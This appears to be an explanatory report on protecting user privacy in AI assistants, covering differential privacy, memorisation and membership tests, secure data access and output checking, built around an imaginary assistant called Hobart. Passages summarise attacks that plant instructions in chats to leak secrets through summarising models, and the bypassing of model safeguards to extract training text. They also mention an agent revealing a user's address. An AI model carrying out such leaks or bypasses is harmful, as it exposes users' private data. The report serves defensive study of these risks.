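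Anthropic's argument about sampling seems strong against an intruder with one particular target. If a study used one conversation in 400, the intruder would have to plant almost 20,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample, and a single chat by the target would still be left out 399 times in 400. The argument is weaker against an intruder who would accept any victim, though nobody seems to have tested such an attack. Manual review may not help much either, since Annamalai and colleagues still extracted the disease without errors when they disguised it as the topic of a harmless-looking request.

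OpenAI's design avoids part of the problem by sorting chats into predefined categories instead of having a model describe them freely. This gives planted instructions far less room to leak a secret. An intruder could still use planted accounts to push a small group above 100 users, though Annamalai and colleagues outline this attack without testing it.

### A usage report with differential privacy

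Liu and colleagues, at Google, designed a system called Urania that gives a formal privacy guarantee for this kind of report. Like Clio, it groups similar chats, but it adds noise when choosing cluster centres and when measuring cluster sizes, and it skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. The model that writes the final description receives only those keywords, not the chats, so an instruction hidden in a chat cannot reach it. The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons of the noisy steps.

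The guarantee was expensive. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics in an ordinary, unprotected summary also appeared in Urania's.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 5 | 8% |

At an ε of 5, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model that compared individual descriptions chose Urania's more than 60% of the time, perhaps because the keywords kept them focused. But it rated both kinds below 1.4 out of 5 for quality, so that result means little. The loss of topics matters more, because a company would publish such a report largely to show the variety of questions people ask.

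Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models and an ε of 25, the intruder's accuracy fell from 100% to 48%, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. At an ε of 50 it was 65%, and with one of the other model families it was still 100%. Google researchers have since applied Urania to people's requests to make and edit images. Their paper, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), states that the summaries will not contain private data even if the keywords do. That is too strong, because differential privacy makes such a leak less likely, by an amount that depends on ε, but does not rule it out.

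Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who discussed their illness in 30 sampled chats could have a total ε 30 times as large. The simplest remedy is to use at most one conversation from each user.

For Hobart's quarterly report, fixed categories and counts of users would be better than written descriptions. The company could replace towns with counties, count each user once in each table, add noise at ε = 0.25 and leave out counts below 100. The noise would typically change a count by less than 6, which would make little difference to a count of 4,000. A year of reports with one table each would have a total ε of 1. Readers would lose the unusual topics that make Clio's output interesting. To include those too, the company could have staff review a smaller set of descriptions and publish them without place or occupation.

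### Why noise does not suit saved memory

Differential privacy requires a result to be almost as likely without a person's record as with it. But an assistant's memory is useful because a user's record changes the answer. Suppose Hobart suggests a vegetarian recipe to 10% of users who have never mentioned their diet. If its answers had to satisfy ε = 1 for each user's record, a user who had said they were vegetarian could get a vegetarian recipe at most 27% of the time, because 0.10 × e is about 0.27.

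Recalling a name would be almost impossible. If Hobart had a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the name of a user's dog, the same limit would let it recall the name at most 0.27% of the time. Getting it right 95% of the time would need an ε of almost 7 for that one answer, and each further answer would add to the total.

The guarantee can still protect the user from everyone else, in a version computer scientists call joint differential privacy. It lets a user's own answers depend on their record as much as necessary, but limits how much the record can affect what all other people receive. For saved memory, keeping each user's notes entirely separate works better than any noise, because other users' answers then don't depend on those notes at all (an ε of zero). The company needs noise only where it deliberately learns from many users together, to produce a usage report or train a model, for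 example.

Joint differential privacy doesn't help with a partner on the same account, because Hobart treats the partner as the user. It is also a poor fit for an agent's messages, where noise could send a buyer collecting a keyboard to the wrong address. Withholding and coarsening are the useful protections for these leaks. The agent can give the buyer only the neighbourhood until the seller accepts an offer, and a landlord can learn that an applicant's income meets the requirement without learning the amount. Hobart could also store less detail, for example by noting that a user avoids alcohol without recording why.

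## Testing what a trained model reveals about its training data

Keeping each user's notes separate stops protecting them once the company trains a model on their chats, because the same model answers everyone.

A language model mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise particular passages, meaning that it gives them an unusually high probability. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a passage y₁ … yₙ after a prompt p is

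P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each token in a ten-token passage a probability of 90%, it produces the whole passage about 35% of the time. At 20% per token, it does so about once in ten million attempts. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), studies have found more memorisation in larger models, and of text that is rare or repeated in the training data.

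An extraction test checks whether a model will reproduce text from its training data. A membership inference test checks whether a particular record was in that data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. An intruder needs the record to run a membership test, so they learn only whether the model was trained on it. That can be serious if a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, because membership reveals the diagnosis. Membership usually matters less for chats, but auditors can use these tests to find traces of training data that extraction tests miss.

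### Extraction from GPT-2 to commercial assistants

In 2021, researchers got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce training text word for word, including people's contact details. In 2023, another team got past ChatGPT's safeguards and extracted training text from it. The standard test now takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

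Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. At best, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

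The companies have since released newer models. A famous novel is also among the easiest texts to extract because copies and quotations of it appear across the web, while most chats probably appear in the training data only once. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on users' chats with a commercial assistant, and outsiders can't easily run one because they don't know which chats a company used. The best evidence comes from open models whose training data researchers can inspect or control.

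### When a correct continuation proves nothing

If a chat contains the words "please let me know if you have any", a model will probably continue with "questions" whether or not it trained on that chat. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. Given text from Wikipedia entries in its training data, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly about 7.5% of the time. It did the same about 1.8% of the time for similar text outside its training data, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

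Cooper and colleagues propose a test for single passages. The auditor scores a passage by the probability the model gives it, scores N similar passages that the model never trained on, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose Hobart's auditor compares one training chat with 999 similar chats that the company kept out of training, and four of the 999 score at least as high. Then p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. If the auditor claims memorisation only when p is 1% or less, a chat the model never saw has at most a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged as memorised. Testing 100,000 such chats could still produce up to 1,000 false claims on average.

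The model must not have seen the comparison passages during training, which is hard to ensure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a test on 10,000 emails of the energy company Enron from the training data of the open Pythia models. The researchers took comparison emails from another public collection, but had to discard many that contained news articles, because the models had probably seen those articles elsewhere.

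A passage can also be memorised without being extractable. Cooper and colleagues found that, for books and Llama 3.1 70B, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a passage could be evidence of memorisation, although nobody could query the model often enough to see the passage appear. They call text "extractable" only if it passes their test and the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

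An auditor should report both results, because what an intruder can extract may change. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) cites research showing that later training can affect whether a model reveals something it learned earlier. A low recovery rate therefore doesn't prove the information is gone.

### Membership tests that never needed the model

Researchers judge a membership test by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members (records in the training data) that the test identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. A test that guesses at random has equal rates.

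Because companies rarely disclose their training data, researchers often assembled test sets of members and non-members after the model was finished. One such set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the two groups can be told apart without using the model. Guessing "member" whenever the latest date in a text was before 2023 found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published method that used a model. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared in each text found 94.7%.

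Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined, though sometimes by a small margin. In the table, the false-positive rate is 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

| Test set | How members and non-members differed | Members found by the best method with a model | Members found without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members were at least six years older | 43.2% | 94.7% |
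| Gutenberg books | The two groups came from slightly different collection methods | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | Non-members were machine translations into English | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research preprints, all earlier months against one month | Much older papers were certain to be members | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research preprints, one month against the next | Topics and vocabulary had shifted | 2.5% | 2.7% |

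Models may still leak information about membership, but these results show that those test sets can't measure it. The methods that don't use a model are a guessing baseline, like the two guessers in the census dispute.

Hobart's auditor could easily make the same mistake. Users who opt out of training may write differently from those who don't, and this month's chats mention different news from last year's. Before trusting any membership test, the auditor should check whether a program given only the texts can separate the two groups.

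### What random insertion found

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which texts to insert into the training data and how many times. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and used the texts they had left out as non-members. Their score is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

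In the largest model tested, the best of four methods scored 0.57 on invented biographies that appeared once in the training data, 0.69 on those that appeared four times, 0.90 on those that appeared 16 times and 1.00 on those that appeared 64 times. A chat that appears only once in a very large training set therefore seems fairly safe from these methods.

A person is probably more exposed than any single chat, because people discuss the same illness or divorce in many conversations. Using different words each time may not protect them, since Wei and colleagues could still recover personal details from models trained on paraphrases of each biography. When the intruder knew only a name and the biography appeared many times, the larger model trained on paraphrases revealed details more accurately than the model trained on exact copies.

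An intruder's success also depends on what they already know. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an intruder who knew most of it could infer the missing detail from an 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy. An intruder who knew only the name was much less accurate.

Wei and colleagues also inserted dialogues in which each speaker had a random username and a described personality. When they gave the model a username and ten personalities, it did little better than guessing. When they gave it a personality and ten usernames, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time for dialogues that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. An auditor who ran only the first test would have missed the leak.

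The models memorised the same texts less when the rest of the training data was larger. They also forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while texts in the last quarter left stronger traces. If a company uses chats to refine an already trained model, the model may be more likely to memorise them, because the chats come late and make up much of a smaller dataset.

Removing a chat from a model after training is difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three methods for making a trained model forget chosen texts, and all three also damaged its knowledge of similar texts that it should have kept. A user who deletes a chat after training therefore can't assume the company can remove it from the model.

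For this later stage of training, *TRAP* (2026) offers a useful baseline. Researchers train two models in the same way on different halves of the private data, then score each passage x from the first half by

log P₁(x) − log P₂(x)

where P₁ is the probability from the model that trained on x, and P₂ is the probability from the other model. Anything that both halves teach cancels out. This requires a second training run, but not a separate one for every user.

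### Planted records and a lower limit on epsilon

Random insertion can also test a company's claim of differential privacy, the limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output. Suppose Hobart's company invents 1,000 records, picks 500 at random and adds them to the training data. After training, the auditor scores all 1,000 by how probable the model finds them, and calls every record above a threshold a member. If the training satisfied differential privacy, the two rates must obey

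true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Rearranged, this gives a lower limit on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

With a true-positive rate of 20%, a false-positive rate of 1% and δ at zero, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. An ε of 2 would limit the true-positive rate to 1% × e², or about 7.4%, so if the company had claimed that value, something would have to be wrong with the training or the calculation.

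That conclusion does not account for sampling error. The rates come from 100 correct claims among 500 members and five false ones among 500 non-members. At the 95% level, the true-positive rate could be as low as 16.6% and the false-positive rate as high as 2.3%. The lower limit falls to just under 2.0, and the test no longer contradicts what the company says. The auditor also has to fix the threshold in advance, because picking the best one afterwards would make lucky results more likely.

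The amount of leakage an audit detects depends heavily on which records are planted. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, tested a small Qwen model that had no privacy protection. When the planted records ended in random tokens, as in earlier audits, the test identified 4.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. When they ended in tokens that appeared nowhere else in the training data, it identified 49.6%. Before allowing for sampling error, these results would imply an ε of at least 1.4 and 3.9 respectively. Panda and colleagues suggest that companies that plant only random records may underestimate how much their models leak.

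One set of planted records can't work well for both an epsilon audit and a leak test in user accounts. The audit needs the records the model is most likely to memorize, because epsilon limits the worst case, while the leak test needs ordinary-looking facts because it estimates what happens to ordinary users.

Panda and colleagues then audited models that they had trained with a theoretical ε of 4. Their best planted records gave a lower limit on ε of about 1, while random ones usually gave a limit close to zero. Part of the gap is statistical, because the auditor made only 100 guesses about which records were in the training data. Even if every guess had been correct, the audit would have shown only that ε was at least 2.99, at 99% confidence. The result also depended on how often the model saw each planted record. In the main experiments it saw each one about 100 times, and when it saw each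 one about once, the lower limit was zero. A company that trains on each chat once could therefore get a lower limit of zero even if its model leaks.

### VaultGemma and the cost of a guarantee

VaultGemma is a small open model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At each step, the training software limits how much any one example can change the parameters, then adds noise. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. By the formula above, a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most about 7.4% of members.

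The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 800 words, rather than a person. Google split long documents across several sequences, packed short ones together, and could include the same document up to seven times. Each repeated sequence counts separately. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the total ε could reach 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million. As with Urania, someone who mentions an illness in many chats gets less protection.

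In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together where the data clearly belong to users, as chats do.

Google tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model. VaultGemma's privacy protection came with a large loss of quality. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy protection may not account for the whole gap. Google estimates that VaultGemma's overall quality is about that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

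Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopaedia articles and used another model to check the claims in them. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were right, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%. A version of Gemma 2 trained on the same data as VaultGemma, but about twice its size, also did better than VaultGemma on both. Human checkers didn't always agree with the automatic scores, though their checks of a different pair of models found a difference in the same direction.

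In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Users would want the same for their personal details. But when the privately trained models in the study had not learned a fact, they tended to state something false instead of leaving the fact out. An auditor testing such a model should expect more invented personal details, like the bank balances in Muse's messages, and will need a guessing baseline to interpret them.

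### Models that leave secure data centres

The UK's secure data centres, known as trusted research environments, faced the same uncertainty over trained models as those in the US. Researchers had begun asking to take models out, and *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the centres' disclosure rules did not deal with these requests satisfactorily. Being unable to export a model also prevents researchers from letting others reproduce their results.

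In 2022, a UK project called GRAIMATTER published recommendations for releasing trained models. GRAIMATTER and a second project, SACRO, supported the development of SACRO-ML, a free software package that checks a model before and after training. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes the package.

SACRO-ML warns researchers about risky settings before they train a model. A decision tree, for instance, sorts people into smaller and smaller groups and makes a prediction for each group. The default setting in a common software library allows a group of one, so the prediction may repeat that person's answer. The data centre can set a larger minimum, in a file researchers can't edit, much as a statistical office sets a minimum count for a table cell.

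After training, the software runs attacks on the model. One attack tests whether a given record was in the training data. It gives the attacker more information than a real intruder would have, including the model's outputs for records known to be in the training data and for records known not to be. Smith and colleagues want to estimate the worst case because a data centre can't control what new attacks people use on a model after it leaves the centre.

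Another test hides one value in a person's record, such as their income, and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. If no value or range stands out, the test answers "don't know". SACRO-ML then compares the results for people in the training data with those for people outside it:

risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of other records guessed correctly

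If the test recovers income for 12% of the training records and 8% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. Any useful model helps people guess incomes even for records outside its training data, so SACRO-ML treats only a ratio above 1 as a leak. This follows the Census Bureau's reasoning about its reconstructed records.

Smith and colleagues also object to judging a model by its average risk, because an average can hide a few badly exposed people, as it did in the census attack. Disclosure checkers look at each cell of a table for the same reason.

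*A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) notes that regulators such as the UK Information Commissioner's Office recognised the risk that trained models can reveal information about their training data, but gave only general advice.

US agencies could go further and treat the weights of any model trained on confidential records as restricted data, a category they do not currently have. They already review synthetic data because it derives from confidential records, and weights derive from them too. A model could then leave a secure centre only after review, or stay inside for approved researchers to query. This seems sensible as a starting point, because releasing weights is hard to reverse and lets anyone query the model without limit. A company that publishes the weights of a model trained on users' chats takes the same risk.

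### Where a general assistant breaks the assumptions

The data centres' tests work best on a table with one row per person. An assistant's training data may contain hundreds of chats from one user, as well as remarks about that user in other people's chats. A test that adds or removes one chat therefore doesn't measure how much the model reveals about a person. Hobart's auditor should instead plant whole accounts, each with an invented user who mentions the same facts in many conversations.

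The tests also assume that somebody knows exactly what the model trained on. An assistant trains on web pages, books and computer-generated text as well as chats, so it may state a user's job because the job was listed on an employer's website. Even the developer may not be able to tell which source an answer came from. Testers can't try every possible value of a missing field either, because a conversation has no fixed fields. Outsiders usually see only the assistant's words, not the probabilities that most membership tests need.

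Hobart's company can solve part of this before its next training run by randomly choosing 1% of the users who allow training and keeping all their chats out of the training data. If most of its two million users allow training, the auditor would have nearly 20,000 people who differ from the rest only by chance. The auditor could then compare the two groups person by person and repeat the comparison for each new model, as long as the company keeps excluding the same people. The auditor would still learn little about people who appear only in other users' chats, because a colleague or former partner may come up in chats from both groups.

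## Controlling access and checking what goes out

Rounding, suppression and noise all make data less useful to honest readers. A statistical office can instead leave its records almost intact, let only approved people work with them, and check every result before releasing it. Researchers who need detailed microdata often get access this way. The office can also end a researcher's access later, which it can't do once it has published a file.

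### The Five Safes

Many offices plan this kind of access with a framework called the Five Safes. An early version dates from 2003, when ONS was considering a facility where academics could analyse sensitive records under controlled conditions. UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* explains how its Secure Lab applies the framework. The table below shortens the five questions that make up the framework on the Five Safes website. The last column suggests how the company behind Hobart, the imaginary assistant, could apply them to the outside reviewers who read its chats.

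| | Question | In a research data centre | For Hobart's outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this use of the data lawful and sensible? | The data's owners approve projects that serve the public good | They may read chats only to judge the quality of answers |
| People | Can the users be trusted? | Researchers need training and authorisation | Each reviewer has training and reports any chat whose author they recognise |
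| Data | Do the data themselves carry a risk? | Staff treat the records to reduce the risk | Software removes names and sends extracts, not whole histories |
| Settings | Does the facility prevent misuse and mistakes? | Researchers work inside the centre's system | Reviewers can't download or copy chats |
| Outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Staff check results before release | Someone checks any chat that a reviewer quotes in a report |

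An office has to consider the five together. If it publishes a file for anyone to download, it can't control projects, people or settings, so all the protection has to come from altering the data. In a secure centre, strict control of everything else lets researchers use records that would be far too detailed to publish. The office has to judge how much detail to allow, because the framework has no equivalent of epsilon.

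Chat companies may also disagree with their users about who counts as a safe person. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies' staff read conversations without users' consent. Training those reviewers would not resolve the complaint, because the two users also say that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were.

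### Checking a table

The output rules of Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service (HBS, 2026) illustrate what a checker looks for. Researchers may not export any count below 10, except counts of missing data. They may show a zero only where no other value was possible, such as Covid vaccinations in 2018. Nobody should be able to work out a small count from totals, including totals in results the service cleared earlier, and no individual may dominate a figure.

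Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course for people who use such centres, has an exercise with incomes in two invented towns:

| | Degree | College | School or none | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Hobbiton | 9 | 11 | 13 | |
| Mean income in Hobbiton | £62,384 | £42,367 | £16,017 | £37,446 |
| People in Bywater | 22 | 29 | 30 | |
| Mean income in Bywater | £98,836 | £28,323 | £12,274 | £41,531 |
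| Mean income in both towns | £88,253 | £32,185 | £13,406 | |

Hobbiton's nine graduates fall below the minimum of 10, so a researcher might withhold both their number and their mean income. But a reader can recover both. Let n be the missing number and m the missing mean. The mean for graduates in both towns gives

n × m + 22 × 98,836 = 88,253 × (n + 22)

and the mean for everyone in Hobbiton gives

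n × m + 11 × 42,367 + 13 × 16,017 = 37,446 × (n + 24)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes n × m and gives n = 9. Either equation then gives a mean of £62,384.

An income figure for Bywater's 22 graduates passes the minimum count but might fail a dominance rule, which protects people who account for most of a total. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, lists two such rules for Ireland's statistical office. Under one, the (n, k) rule, a figure fails if its n largest contributors make up more than k% of the total. If one Bywater graduate earned £1.2 million, or 55% of the group's combined income of £2.17 million, the figure would fail with n set at 1 and k at 50.

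Under the p% rule, a figure fails if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest to within p%. If the second-highest earner makes £60,000, they can subtract this from the total and conclude that the top earner makes at most £2.11 million. That estimate is 76% too high, so the total passes if p is 10. The two rules can disagree because only the p% rule depends on what another contributor could work out.

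Merging the degree and college groups solves both problems. The new group has 20 people in Hobbiton and 51 in Bywater, and the top earner's share of Bywater's total falls to 40%. This works only if the researcher has not already taken out the original table.

### How reliable the checkers are

Some centres apply such rules strictly. Others treat them as a starting point and let a checker approve a count of 7 if it is harmless, or refuse a count of 15 if it isn't. In *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, Alves and Ritchie write that many statisticians consider this principles-based approach the gold standard because it improves both confidentiality and the usefulness of results. Some agencies worry that it takes too much work, but Alves and Ritchie say the evidence contradicts this.

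Principles-based checking depends more on the person doing it than rules-based checking does, and there seems to be no published measure of how often two checkers make the same decision about the same file. A centre could measure this by having two checkers review some of the same files independently. It would need to allow for chance, because two people who each refused a random 5% of files would agree on 90.5% of them. The number of files that both refuse is more informative than the overall agreement rate.

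Software can take over the routine checks, and Five Safes' *Safe Outputs* recommends tools such as SACRO and sdcTable for this. The French secure data centre CASD went further in 2023, when it introduced a model, trained on files that its experts had accepted or refused, to flag risky exports for an expert to review. *Enhancing Statistical Disclosure Control using Large Language Models* (Rigaud, 2025) describes a newer version that rates each file separately and uses language models to get extra information. The language models identify columns that contain headcounts, so that software can compare the numbers with the minimum. They also distinguish code from data and free text, and check whether a person could read the file.

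This division of work seems sensible, since a language model can recognise a headcount under an unfamiliar column name and an expert still reviews flagged files. But a model trained on past decisions will repeat the experts' mistakes, because some files labelled "accepted" may have exposed people without the expert noticing.

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A copyright lawsuit has tested controlled access to chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers later joined. In May 2025, the publishers asked for a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million but disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over all of them. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that it did.

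According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from ChatGPT Enterprise business customers. OpenAI's software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers. The publishers and their experts could then see the logs under a court order that required confidentiality. Wang later extended access to a second group of plaintiffs in the combined litigation.

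In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private without a name on it, and that the users had no chance to object. The publishers had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for those and describe the rest with statistics. It also pointed out that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models.

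A Times spokesperson told Fox News that OpenAI was misleading its users and that users' privacy was not at risk. Wang called the users' privacy concerns sincere but found that the confidentiality order and the removal of identifying details addressed them. Wang also considered the other chats relevant, because OpenAI's defence relied on the other ways people use ChatGPT.

OpenAI was right that removing names gives weak protection, as the experiments with interviews showed. Even if the publishers' experts could identify who wrote only one conversation in 10,000, that would be 2,000 conversations. Most of the protection therefore came from the confidentiality order, which limits what the experts may do with a chat but can't stop them from recognising someone they know.

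OpenAI's proposal resembles remote execution, in which a researcher sends a program to a statistical office and gets back only the results. The proposal would have exposed far fewer people. But researchers can usually trust the office to run the program properly, while the publishers would have had to rely on their opponent to do the search. A neutral expert with access to the logs might have solved both problems.

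District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, writing that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Ten days later, Wang called the amount OpenAI had removed from the logs "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). That instruction follows the logic of the Five Safes, since strict limits on who can see data should allow the data to stay more detailed, although the people who do have access then see more.

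Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. Their lawyer said the company had misrepresented its ability to search its logs, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The publishers also alleged that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the Times sued, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that by early November the court had not decided whether OpenAI's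 use of the articles was lawful.

### Keeping notes apart

Storing each user's notes separately serves the same purpose in an assistant as a secure room. The software looks up notes by account before the model sees anything, so no wording of a question can make the model reveal another user's notes. An auditor should check that lookup and everything that users still share, such as caches. Separate storage doesn't protect a user's notes from a partner who uses the same login.

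Dividing a user's memory by subject is meant to deal with leaks inside that user's account. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested this with seven models on PersistBench, the set of invented cases in which irrelevant memories can distort an answer. A separate model sorted each user's memories under headings such as health, finance and employment. One version gave it eleven fixed headings, and another let it add its own.

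| Memories the model received | Cases with leakage between subjects | Cases where it failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| All, in one list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| All, under eleven fixed headings | about 50.5% | 24.4% |
| All, under headings the sorting model could add to | about 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only those similar enough to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

With flexible headings, leakage fell for every model, by 8.8 percentage points on average, and the models used helpful memories slightly more often. This is a good result for such a simple change, but nearly half of these deliberately difficult cases still failed. The headings don't restrict access, because the model can still read every memory. They also help less with memories that belong to several subjects, such as a house move after a divorce. Each case had at most 16 memories, while a real user may have hundreds.

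Hobart's software could instead pass the model only the memories under the relevant heading. Hannoon and colleagues did not test this, but the last row of the table suggests the likely problem. To recommend a restaurant near a user's office, the model needs notes about both work and diet, and software that picked only one heading would leave out the other.

A temporary chat, which the assistant leaves out of its history and memory, avoids the sorting problem. But it helps only users who know in advance that a conversation will be sensitive. Someone who starts by asking about tiredness may not expect to discuss a pregnancy ten messages later.

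### Deleting a chat

Users who realise too late that a chat was sensitive can delete it, but by then the assistant may have copied facts from it into notes, summaries and a search index. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that these copies usually sit in storage the company can search, unlike what a model has learned in training. The company can therefore find and delete them if it has kept track of where they came from.

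Hobart could record which chats each note drew on. When a user deletes one of those chats, the software would delete the note and write a new one from the remaining chats. A note about the user's diet should stay if other chats mention the diet, but if only the deleted chat did, the note should be deleted along with anything Hobart inferred from it. Loomba and Leong explain that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so deleting only what the user typed may not satisfy the law.

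An auditor can test deletion by planting a fact in one chat and a related fact in another, deleting the first chat, and then looking for both facts in the stored notes and the answers. The notes need checking because a model may leave one unused for months and then use it in an answer. The auditor should repeat the search after Hobart next rewrites its summaries, in case the software restores the deleted fact from an older copy.

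### Asking the user, or checking the answer

Hobart could also ask for permission before it uses a sensitive memory. This works well for messages its agent sends, because the user can see who will receive a fact and refuse. A permission request on the user's phone might have stopped Muse from giving Matt Robb's address to a buyer. Asking works badly on the kitchen speaker, because any visitor who hears "May I use your note about kidney disease?" learns about the disease. People who get such requests all day will probably start approving them without reading them, so Hobart should save them for a few subjects and for messages to outsiders.

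The closest counterpart to output checking is a second model that checks each draft before it goes out. It needs information about who will receive the draft and what the user asked for. Like the checkers at HBS, it also needs a record of what the same recipient has already received. The checking model that Yang and colleagues tested had information about what each task permitted. A checker in real use would have to work that out. It would also have to avoid revealing secrets through what it blocks, because refusals can reveal them.

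### Too many answers for human checkers

Even a research data centre struggles to check everything that leaves it. *Output checking*, from the ESSNet on Statistical Disclosure Control, a network of European statistical offices, noted by 2011 that the growing use of research facilities was adding to the work of checking. Researchers can wait for a checker to read a few tables, but an assistant's users expect an answer in seconds.

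Suppose Hobart's two million users each get ten answers a day, and one answer in 1,000 leaks something. If checking an answer took five minutes, reading all 20 million would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days. If a checking model caught 95% of the leaks and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless answers, the day would look like this:

| | Answers | Stopped | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
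| Harmless | 19,980,000 | 199,800 | 19,780,200 |

More than nine in ten of the stopped answers would be harmless, and reviewing them all would take about 2,300 full-time staff. A thousand leaks a day would still get through. CASD can send its alerts to an expert because it handles far fewer files, but Hobart's model would have to make nearly all its decisions without human review.

Hobart's company should therefore save its human checkers for releases that can wait, such as the quarterly usage report and any transcripts it sends to outside reviewers. The user is the obvious person to check the agent's most sensitive messages. Staff can also read a random sample of ordinary answers afterwards to estimate how often the checking model misses a leak, but by then a visitor may already have heard the leaked information.

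## Setting a tolerable risk, reporting it and testing again

Some leaks will get past all these protections, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A statistical office does this before each release by weighing the risk against the usefulness of the data.

### The risk and utility map

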